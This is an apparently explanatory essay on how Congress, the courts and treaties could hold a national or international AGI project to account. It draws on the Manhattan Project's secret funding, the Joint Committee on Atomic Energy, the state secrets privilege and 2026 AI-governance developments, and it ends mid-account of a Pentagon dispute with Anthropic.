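# Constitutional checks on a national AGI project compared with the accountability of an international body

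## What are the two kinds of project, and what does it mean to hold one to account?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. A government that controlled it could gain a large military and economic lead, and would depend less on the soldiers, analysts and officials that governments now have to act through. If one state builds AGI alone, the checks on its government come mostly from its own courts, legislature, elections and press. If several states build it together, the checks come from a treaty and its voting rules, the other member governments, and whatever control each national parliament keeps over its own ministers.

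Writers set different thresholds for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes AGI as matching or beating people in every cognitive domain and also surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much harder condition to meet. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) uses a definition based on effects. His "transformative AI" is AGI capable enough that, if fully deployed, it could profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security. These differences would matter if a law or treaty attached a duty to the arrival of AGI, because a government could choose the definition under which the duty had not yet begun.

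### National and international projects

A national AGI project is an effort to build AGI that one government owns, directs or controls through contractors. In the most literal version, the government runs the programme itself, with its own staff and data centres and money from the public budget. It could instead hire the leading AI companies, setting the goals and paying for the work their researchers do. Or it could leave the laboratories privately owned and direct them by licensing them, investing in them, or just telling them what it wants.

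An overseer's job would differ in each case. A legislature normally has to approve a state agency's funding. A contract provides a written record, though the company may treat parts of it as trade secrets. If the state directs a private laboratory informally, there may be no statute, contract or budget line for an outsider to ask about.

These forms can overlap. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control, possibly by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts and direct the allocation of scarce supplies. Read literally, the Act might let the president take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. The companies would keep their shareholders,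 but the result might still closely resemble nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, public-private partnership and a government-led coalition as possible routes to a US project, and treats the choice between a purely domestic project and one with foreign partners as an open question.

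An international AGI project is one that several governments sponsor and oversee under a treaty or similar agreement. One version is a coalition with a dominant member, which supplies most of the laboratories and chips and runs the project day to day. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), for example, would give countries other than the United States a real say over only a small number of decisions. A body under the United Nations would be far broader and would answer in principle to nearly every state. Bostrom doubts that one will come about, because the people who now hold the power and the money may have little reason to fund it, international organisations are often slow, and the treaty talks alone could take too long. These reasons don't address how well its members would oversee such a body if it did exist.

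A coalition in which the leading country decides almost everything is hard to distinguish from a national project with foreign participants. The difference probably depends on whether any other government has the right to demand information or block a decision.

Bostrom prefers a third option, in which private companies build AGI, sell shares to investors worldwide, and work under rules that the host government sets. He thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this.

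### Where matters stand in December 2026

No state runs a declared AGI project, but one could exist in secret. The United States hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from almost all of Congress. Private companies lead AGI development, and their chief executives decide when to release a new model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions. Gibbons acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it.

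Washington's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind, so the accord covers more than superhuman systems. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place later White House statements list SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

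- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the repairs happen.

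The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committee's deadline is the least firm, since the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

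None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation in response to an alarming run of safety failures. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That seems right under the current terms, since each company picks its own auditor and the minimum standards due in January are internal.

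The best-known call for an actual national project came earlier, in November 2024, when all twelve members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved a report whose first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The comparison has caught on in government. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But the commission's plan looks more like a large contracting scheme than a government laboratory. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of others. Neither step gives anyone the job of overseeing the programme.

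By 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and news reports had described early talks between Trump officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or profit-sharing. Adam Thierer discusses both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and he opposes both kinds. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that an economy finds out through competition between firms. A government that co-owned AI systems would, in his view, choose which firms and technical approaches to support on political grounds. Thierer also argues that state control of information technology endangers speech and freedom.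 He would address the risks of AI through broad taxes or general regulation.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should use the Defense Production Act to nationalise the AI companies without compensating their owners. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and says almost everyone outside the laboratories has to guess what happens inside them. He also considers regulation on the industry's terms inadequate. By his account, a draft bill that Anthropic supports would have regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

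Thierer and Ackerman both fear concentrated power, but they disagree about who is dangerous when holding it. Ackerman's complaint about visibility would apply equally to a government laboratory whose work is classified, meaning that the law restricts information about it to people who have clearance and need to know it. In Thierer's competitive market, customers can switch providers, which has some value, but they have no right to an explanation when they leave.

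### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or the general public. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition therefore has three parts: information, judgement and sanction. Accountability is weak at best if one of them is missing, as when a committee reads secret reports but can do nothing about them, or a court can punish but cannot get the evidence.

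The White House accord meets this definition only in part. The internal team and the auditor would give information to the board committee, and both the auditor and the committee could form a judgement. The board can presumably dismiss a manager. But the accord gives no outside body a new power to impose anything, and none of its four layers gives Congress or the public a right to see the reports.

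The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell distinguished two kinds of accountability by who demands it. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998), he used "vertical accountability" for what citizens do to hold those in power to account through voting, public demands and the press. "Horizontal accountability" meant oversight by other state agencies, such as courts and legislatures, that have the legal authority to act against unlawful conduct and are willing and able to use it. By this definition, a legislature that has full legal powers but never uses them is not a horizontal check. O'Donnell had newer democracies in mind, many of them in Latin America, where elections were fairly free but presidents did much as they pleased between them.

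Both of his terms apply only loosely to an international project. The closest equivalent to a horizontal check is the other member governments, which can question and perhaps outvote one another. Citizens seldom elect the management of an international body, so they can usually hold it to account only through their own government. Bostrom points out that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so even a perfectly democratic national project there would leave the other 95.8% without a vote on it.

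Accountability, as Bovens defines it, mostly means having to explain an action after taking it. With AGI, some mistakes may be impossible to undo, so the comparison should also cover the power to stop an action beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a national project includes such a power by giving a board of technical experts legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models.

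That gives four questions to ask about any check, in either kind of project:

1. Who learns what the project does?
2. Who may judge it?
3. Who can stop it, or punish the people who run it?
4. How soon can they act?

### Fast takeoff

Speed matters for any powerful programme, but especially for AGI, because it could lead to a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI within months or a few years. An AI that could do AI research would help build its successor, which would do the research faster still. If the next generation of AI took twelve months to build, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, the following four would take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and all four would arrive within the second year. An auditor who began examining the first system at the end of the first year and took eleven months to report would be describing a system three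 generations out of date. These numbers are only illustrative. Real development times may not shrink so neatly, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could stretch out the jump or prevent it altogether.

Bostrom expects any governance structure to come under great strain in such a period, because the stakes rise while everything around the structure is changing. An arrangement that suits the start of the project would also have to last until the end. Forethought suggests that, if the jump were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Another note in the same series proposes that the United States halt frontier development for one month once AI crosses certain thresholds, and that governments use the month to draft treaties on what comes next. The note acknowledges that enforcement might not work, and that the plan is feasible only if governments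 can agree quickly enough.

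## Can a legislature oversee a project it is not told about?

A legislature can question or stop a secret programme only if some of its members know it exists. During the Second World War, the US War Department built the atomic bomb with money from a Congress that knew almost nothing about it. After the war, Congress set up a committee to oversee the nuclear weapons programme, with more access to a secret programme than perhaps any committee before or since.

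### How Congress paid for the bomb without knowing

The Army took charge of the bomb programme in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, let each person know only what their job required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, Groves applied this rule to members of Congress too, and nobody could get access just by holding an office. Applying the rule to Congress was easy while the programme was small, because the War Department could pay for it with money Congress had already voted for other purposes. Most of the money came from the Army's engineering budget and from a vaguely named account called "Expediting Production". According to Groves's own totals, quoted in Pry (2010), *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, the project received about $2.3 billion and had spent $2.19 billion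 of it by the end of 1946.

In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator who chaired a committee on waste in war spending, began an inquiry that might have exposed the Manhattan Project. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to postpone it until after the war. The War Department also refused to let the committee visit the plutonium works near Pasco, in Washington State. Late that year a Washington Post columnist wrote that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in the state. The wire services picked up the story, but the government's Office of Censorship had it withdrawn before it spread far. Truman did not learn what the project was until he became president in April 1945.

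By early 1944 the project needed more money than it could borrow from other accounts. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the financial year starting that July, and they could not get it without telling someone in Congress. President Roosevelt told Stimson to brief the leaders of both parties. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, were to brief them with him.

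Stimson, Bush and Marshall met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, in his office on 18 February 1944, along with the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the project's history, its cost so far and the likely total. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon would probably be, and Marshall described its place in the plan for winning the war. The congressmen promised their full support. In June Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators, which brought the number of members briefed to seven, in a Congress of more than 500. The senators were the majority leader, Alben Barkley, the minority leader, Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

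Groves later explained that the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the spending bill it had put the request. Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin, and the three would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who traced the 1944 bill, puts the hidden sum at $800 million. She read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had asked about it. The people involved also avoided putting it in writing. One senator was invited to the briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going.

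Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee who liked to inspect military sites for waste, came closer than any other member to breaking this arrangement. The War Department talked him out of a visit in 1943, but he tried again in February 1945. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, gives an unusually frank account of what happened next. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had just told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Engel did and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that the country's best scientists and companies stood behind it. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending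 on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

Engel agreed not to object on the House floor in return for a promised visit. In May 1945, two months before the first bomb test, he and four other members of the committee spent two days at the uranium plants in Tennessee. They came back convinced the money had been well spent.

In every one of these episodes, officials told Congress something because they needed money or feared a public row about it. The power of the purse therefore had some force even under extreme secrecy, but most members who asked got only reassurance and a few cost figures. The seven leaders learned far more, but they had promised silence, so they could hardly ask an independent scientist whether Bush was right.

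Pry calls it a myth that Congress played no part, and argues that the project would have been impossible without the leaders who found the money and protected the secret. That is fair as history, but it describes help more than oversight. Bush made a better case for the arrangement in a 1949 book, where he wrote that politicians are good at judging whom to trust. On his account, Congress put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. This worked for Congress in that Stimson was honest with the leaders about what he was building. But a legislature that relies on trust has no good way to find out when it has trusted the wrong person.

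The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress better than from the Soviet Union, whose spies inside the project passed on technical details of the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. It also describes the project as the template for secret Cold War programmes, which had hidden budgets and gave Congress minimal notice. British governments also hid nuclear programmes from Parliament.

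Pry suspects that American politics is now too partisan for that degree of trust to be possible again. Edmondson is less sure. People in Congress told her that somebody would tell the press, but she points out that only a few senior members of the military and intelligence committees would know such a secret, and they tend to be discreet.

### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy permanent. It restricted information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power. The restriction applied as soon as the information existed, so a physicist's new idea about bomb design was secret even if no official had reviewed it.

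The same Act set up a strong overseer inside Congress. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb programme from the Army, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, watched over the agency. No party could hold more than five of each chamber's nine seats. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether Congress should copy the committee for intelligence work, explains what made it so unusual:

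- The agency had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work, and ordered every other agency to hand over any nuclear information the committee asked for.
- All bills mainly about atomic energy went to this one committee. It is the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to both chambers, and when the chambers disagreed, its own members negotiated the compromise.
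- It had about 20 staff, when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks, and it could also use the agency's own staff and facilities.
- From 1951 the agency had to lay certain decisions before the committee and wait 30 days, which gave Congress time to block them. The first decisions of this kind concerned sharing nuclear data with other countries.

The last of these powers matters most for AGI, because the committee could use it before a decision took effect. The committee often got its way by threatening to use it. Congress could not simply bring it back, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a resolution that never goes to the president for signature.

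Stuart Symington's career illustrates the value of the right to information. He sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years and also led a Foreign Relations subcommittee that asked the military where it kept nuclear weapons abroad. The military refused to say. He learned where the weapons were, and how many there were, only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. But the committee guarded its secrets from the rest of Congress, so nearly all the other members still voted without seeing the information themselves.

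For a long time, the committee also wanted what the agency wanted. A 1961 study by the legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal found that the committee's essence was a "positive sense of mission" to develop nuclear power and weapons. In the early 1950s the committee pressed a willing but cautious agency to expand, and some observers credit the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. When Symington joined, he was shocked by how close it was to the agency and the Pentagon, and especially by how much influence the admiral in charge of nuclear submarines had over it. By 1976 Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

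Part of the charge is that the committee was slow to question reactor safety. Doubts grew outside the committee first, and began to divide its members only around 1970. Defenders can reply that Congress as a whole wanted a large nuclear arsenal in the 1950s, so a committee that pushed for one was representing Congress faithfully. But a committee that has promised results tends to treat bad news as an obstacle, and one that Congress created to help win a race to AGI would face a similar danger.

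The U.S. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977, after other committees had spent several years taking over its subjects. When it repealed the committee's part of the Act, it preserved the right to information by requiring the energy secretary and the new nuclear safety regulator to keep the ordinary committees "fully and currently informed." No single committee inherited the Joint Committee's other powers.

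The Congressional Research Service also cautions anyone who wants to copy the model that the committee was fairly passive for its first three years, and that its power came as much from particular personalities and circumstances as from the statute. In a fast takeoff, a new committee might not have three years to become an active overseer.

### Who may know today

The president writes the rules for most secrets outside the nuclear field. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order let the president, the vice president, the heads of agencies and the officials they choose classify information. It forbade them to classify anything to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but the official who classifies the information is usually the first to judge whether that rule has been broken. The order covered only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, so a private laboratory's research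 would stay outside the system until the government hired the laboratory or took it over. Congress could change that by treating AGI research as it treated nuclear data in 1946, but then even fewer outsiders could check the work.

A national AGI project inside the Defense Department would probably become a special access programme, which admits only people on its own list. A top-secret clearance alone is not enough to get in. By law the department must notify Congress's defence committees at least 30 days before starting such a programme, and must report on all of them every year. But the defence secretary can waive the report for a programme if including it would harm national security. For these "waived" programmes, the secretary has to inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. This resembles the arrangement of 1944, except that the law now requires the briefing.

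A separate rule covers covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad without revealing the American role. The president must normally report these to the full intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. After 180 days the president must either inform the rest of the committees or explain in writing why not. Building AGI at home would not obviously count as covert action, so this rule might not apply to the project itself, but it could apply if the government used the finished system to interfere in another country.

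Briefed members can do little with what they hear, because they may not share it with colleagues who lack access, with voters or, in the most restricted cases, with their own staff. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president by hand that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not properly evaluate what he had heard without staff or counsel. A senator briefed on an AGI project would be in a worse position, because the subject is harder.

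The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The chamber can still punish a member who does this, or take away the committee seat that gave them access. The Senate intelligence committee can also lawfully vote to release a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. A single senator cannot do that alone, but can complain about a briefing. Edmondson recalls Senator Mike Lee storming out of one in 2020, after the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and saying on camera how little officials had been willing to answer.

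### What the power of the purse can reach

The American government may spend public money only if Congress has voted for it. This looks like the strongest check on an AGI project, because the project would need huge amounts of computing power, but it is a weak one if most members don't know what they are funding.

Congress now handles most secret spending through classified annexes, which contain the amounts and instructions omitted from the public bill. A member outside the relevant committee can usually arrange to read the annex in a secure room, which is an improvement on 1944, when there was nothing to read. Reading the annex still takes effort and some expertise, and a member who finds something alarming cannot explain to the public why they are voting no. Edmondson, who reads spending bills for a living, says she would have passed over "expediting production".

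A more basic problem arises if the money isn't public. The Manhattan Project's leaders went to Rayburn's office because they could no longer pay for the bomb without Congress. If AI companies built AGI with their investors' money and the government only directed them, the officials in charge might never have to ask Congress for funds. Members could also have far less to notice if the project used data centres the companies already ran. By February 1945, by contrast, about 120,000 people worked at the bomb project's sites, and Patterson complained that constituents kept telling their congressmen about it.

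The Iran-Contra affair is the best-known American case of officials getting around a spending ban with outside money. In 1984 Congress barred the defence and intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. White House staff kept the rebels supplied with donations from private citizens and foreign governments, and later with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. The ban was clear enough, but Congress had no routine way to see money it had not approved, and it did not find out about the scheme until late 1986.

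Congress would still have other tools against a privately funded project. It can pass laws that bind the companies directly, demand documents and testimony, and refuse the contracts that make cooperation with the government worthwhile. All of these work best when members know about the project. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended would weaken Congress's power to refuse contracts, since the government normally has to pay to cancel such a contract early.

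### When the briefers don't understand it either

Bush could tell Rayburn roughly how the bomb would work and how much it would destroy, but the people who build an advanced AI model often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer or confidently predict what it will do in a new situation. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked on national security law in the White House, examines how this affects oversight in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the outer box as the usual secrecy around national security work and the inner box as the AI system, whose reasoning can be obscure even to its makers.

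Secrecy and opacity are each easier to deal with alone. If a programme is secret but its workings are clear, a few trusted people with clearance can check it for everyone else. If an AI system is opaque but public, thousands of outsiders can test it and compare what they find. When a system is both secret and opaque, few people can oversee it, and the officials they question may not know the answers.

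Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI, for instance to analyse intelligence, where problems begin before anything reaches Congress. A Lawfare review of the book explains that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially one trained by a private contractor, and so will find it harder to judge whether an operation is legal. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* says this shifts power from agency lawyers to engineers. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* adds that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials. Congress and the courts are poorly placed to catch such mistakes early because, as Deeks argued in a lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University, both mostly react to what has already happened.

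Overseers can learn something about the inner box without following every calculation inside the model. They can have the model tested for dangerous abilities, read the records of what it did, and ask whether the project fixed the faults that its own staff found. But whoever does this work needs clearance and technical skill, and must not depend on the project for a job. The Joint Committee's staff of 20 would be a more useful example to follow here than the eight-leader briefing.

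One of Deeks's remedies is a statute modelled on the law for covert action. Congress would list the riskiest uses of AI in national security, and the president would have to approve each one and notify the committees. This would at least establish who was responsible and prevent agencies from drifting into a dangerous use that no one had decided on. It would do less about the inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, since a president can sign an approval without understanding the system. If Congress copied the covert-action law in full, it would also keep the exception that lets the president tell only eight members of Congress. In other work, Deeks has pointed to technology companies and foreign allies as further checks, because both see parts of secret programmes that the public does not.

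### A new joint committee?

In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which proposes a new committee of both chambers. The think tank is concerned about automated AI research, the likeliest route to a fast takeoff, and considers the threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

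A select committee is normally a temporary body that looks into one subject. Most joint committees have had limited oversight powers and could not send bills to the floor, so the name alone would not make this one nearly as strong as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Its strength would depend heavily on whether Congress created it by statute. One Congressional Research Service analyst thought that the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored its duty to inform the Joint Committee if that duty had been set out only in a congressional resolution without the force of law. The new committee would also need rights over the companies, since they hold most of the information about automated research.

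Gibbons describes a related effort on nuclear weapons, where members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to order a first strike alone by requiring agreement beforehand. A select committee that only held hearings would have no power to withhold such agreement.

Congress has turned down a revival of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy model before. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed replacing it with either a joint committee of that kind or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and spending. That October the Senate changed its committee rules and both chambers passed bills to reorganise the intelligence agencies, but none of these measures included the joint committee.

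## Can courts review what a government does in the name of national security?

Courts, like Congress, can do little about a secret programme until somebody outside it finds out. Federal judges cannot open their own inquiries, so they must wait for somebody to bring a complaint, which they decide on the evidence the two sides present. But a judge can order the government to stop, which no committee of Congress can do alone.

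Suppose the United States runs a secret AGI programme, and a journalist believes it trains its models on private emails that intelligence agencies collected for other purposes. The journalist sues, arguing that this is an unreasonable search under the Constitution. The case could fail at several points before any judge rules on that argument.

### Showing an injury

To sue in a federal court, a person needs standing, which means a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could put right. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. They often spoke to people who were likely targets, and some had started flying abroad to meet them instead of phoning. The Supreme Court rejected the suit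 by five votes to four because they had not shown that the injury they feared was "certainly impending".

The majority thought too many things had to happen before the plaintiffs would be harmed. The government would have to target one of their contacts, use this law instead of another power, get approval from a special surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and pick up the plaintiffs' side of the conversation. The majority also refused to count the cost of the flights, because people could then create standing by spending money to avoid an unlikely harm. The dissenters replied that the interception was about as likely as most future events that courts take seriously.

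The journalist would probably lose in the same way, because only the programme's staff would know whose emails were in the training data. In *Clapper* the justices also rejected the idea of officials telling a judge in private whether the plaintiffs were under surveillance, since a terrorist could then file a lawsuit to find out whether he was being watched.

A leak can give people the evidence they need to challenge a secret programme in court. Four months after *Clapper*, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records, and the government then confirmed that the programme existed. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the government held its records. In 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

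Courts also turn away people with more general complaints. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer could not sue to make the CIA publish its accounts, because his grievance was the same as every other taxpayer's. In 1997 it held that individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a loss of legislative power. A senator who heard about an AGI programme in a restricted briefing therefore could not simply take the matter to a judge.

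### Suits over secret contracts

Some disputes are so bound up with secrets that courts refuse to hear them at all. Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, a guide for Congress, trace this rule, which lawyers call the Totten bar, to *Totten v. United States* (1876). The estate of a Union spy from the Civil War sued for his unpaid wages, and the Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the spy and the government had both agreed to keep the work secret.

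In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Court extended this rule beyond spies. The government had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and accused its contractors of failing to perform. The contractors had a plausible defence, but a court could not test it without exposing stealth technology. The Court left both sides where they stood "when they knocked on the courthouse door", and reasoned that both must have accepted this risk when they signed.

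The journalist has no contract with the programme, so the Totten bar would probably not apply. It would be a more serious problem for an AI company that built the model under a secret contract. Suppose the contract forbade the government to use the model for mass surveillance of Americans, and the company came to believe officials were doing so anyway. If the company could prove the breach only by revealing what the programme did, a court might well refuse to enforce the term. A safety condition in a secret contract may therefore depend on little more than the government's willingness to honour it.

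### The state secrets privilege

If the journalist had standing, the government could still withhold the evidence. The state secrets privilege lets it keep information out of a civil case when disclosure would harm national security. The privilege's modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which began when a military aircraft testing secret electronic equipment crashed, killing three civilians on board. Their widows sued for negligence and asked for the official accident report, but the Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge. The judge then ruled for the widows, but the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force.

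The procedure works like this:

1. The head of the department that controls the information claims the privilege in writing, after considering the matter personally. Only the government can claim it, so officials have to step into a private lawsuit if they want to protect a secret there.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret.
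3. The judge looks harder if the other side badly needs the evidence. This can mean reading it in private, but a judge who is already satisfied by the government's explanation should not insist on doing so.
4. If the claim succeeds, the evidence stays out, however much the other side needs it.

In *Reynolds*, the Air Force had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew. The Court thought this offer made the accident report less necessary, and accepted the government's secrecy claim without reading the report.

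Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. It described poor maintenance, including the lack of heat shields that should have protected the engines from fire. The families argued that the report contained nothing about secret equipment and that the government had deceived the Supreme Court, but they lost again. As Elsea and Liu recount, a judge found in 2004 that the report might have revealed something about Air Force engineering, even if it revealed nothing about the equipment or the mission, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal. The courts never found that the Air Force had lied, but no judge in the original case had seen the report when the Supreme Court established the modern privilege.

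Judges also hesitate to release harmless-looking fragments, because an expert could piece together a secret from them. Under this "mosaic theory", a data centre's electricity bill might count as sensitive because, together with the centre's chip orders, it could help a rival government estimate the size of the model the programme was training.

When the privilege excludes evidence, a case can sometimes go on without it, but courts disagree about how often they should dismiss the whole case instead. The journalist's suit would be at particular risk of dismissal, because almost all the evidence for it would be inside the programme.

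The Supreme Court strengthened the government's position twice in March 2022. One of the cases was *United States v. Zubaydah*, in which a Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about how the agency had treated him at a secret site in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the site existed, but the US government had never confirmed it, and the justices ruled that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation. A court might therefore refuse to make an AGI programme's contractors testify, even if newspapers had already reported on the programme.

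The second case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, began after an FBI informant spied on mosques in southern California in 2006 and 2007. Three Muslim men sued, saying the FBI had targeted them for their religion. They pointed to a 1978 surveillance law under which a judge can examine secret material in private to decide whether surveillance was lawful, and argued that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed, because Congress would have to use clear language to limit the privilege. The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated that court's later ruling too. Fifteen years after the men sued, no court had yet decided whether the FBI discriminated against them.

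*Fazaga* suggests that Congress, in a law creating an AGI programme, could explicitly allow judges to examine the programme's secrets in private and rule on them. The government might reply that the state secrets privilege comes partly from the Constitution, which would limit what Congress can take away. The justices left open whether it does.

In *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), the government invoked the state secrets privilege when a judge tried to find out whether it had obeyed his order. James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, had ordered officials to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan deportees, but the planes continued and the men were imprisoned in El Salvador. Boasberg asked for details of the flights and was willing to receive them under seal, but the government claimed they were state secrets. He used other evidence to find probable cause that officials were in criminal contempt,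 which the government challenged on appeal. If a judge ordered an AGI programme to stop training a model, there might be no other evidence of whether the training had stopped.

### Two rulings on Anthropic

Even if a court considered the merits of a journalist's challenge, the judge would not decide afresh whether the programme was necessary. On security questions, courts often practise judicial deference, accepting the executive's judgement instead of forming their own. Two 2026 rulings about the AI company Anthropic are the best current evidence of how far this deference extends in cases about AI. Both courts considered the merits, largely because so little of the dispute was secret.

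The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the department insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026 and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without those restrictions.

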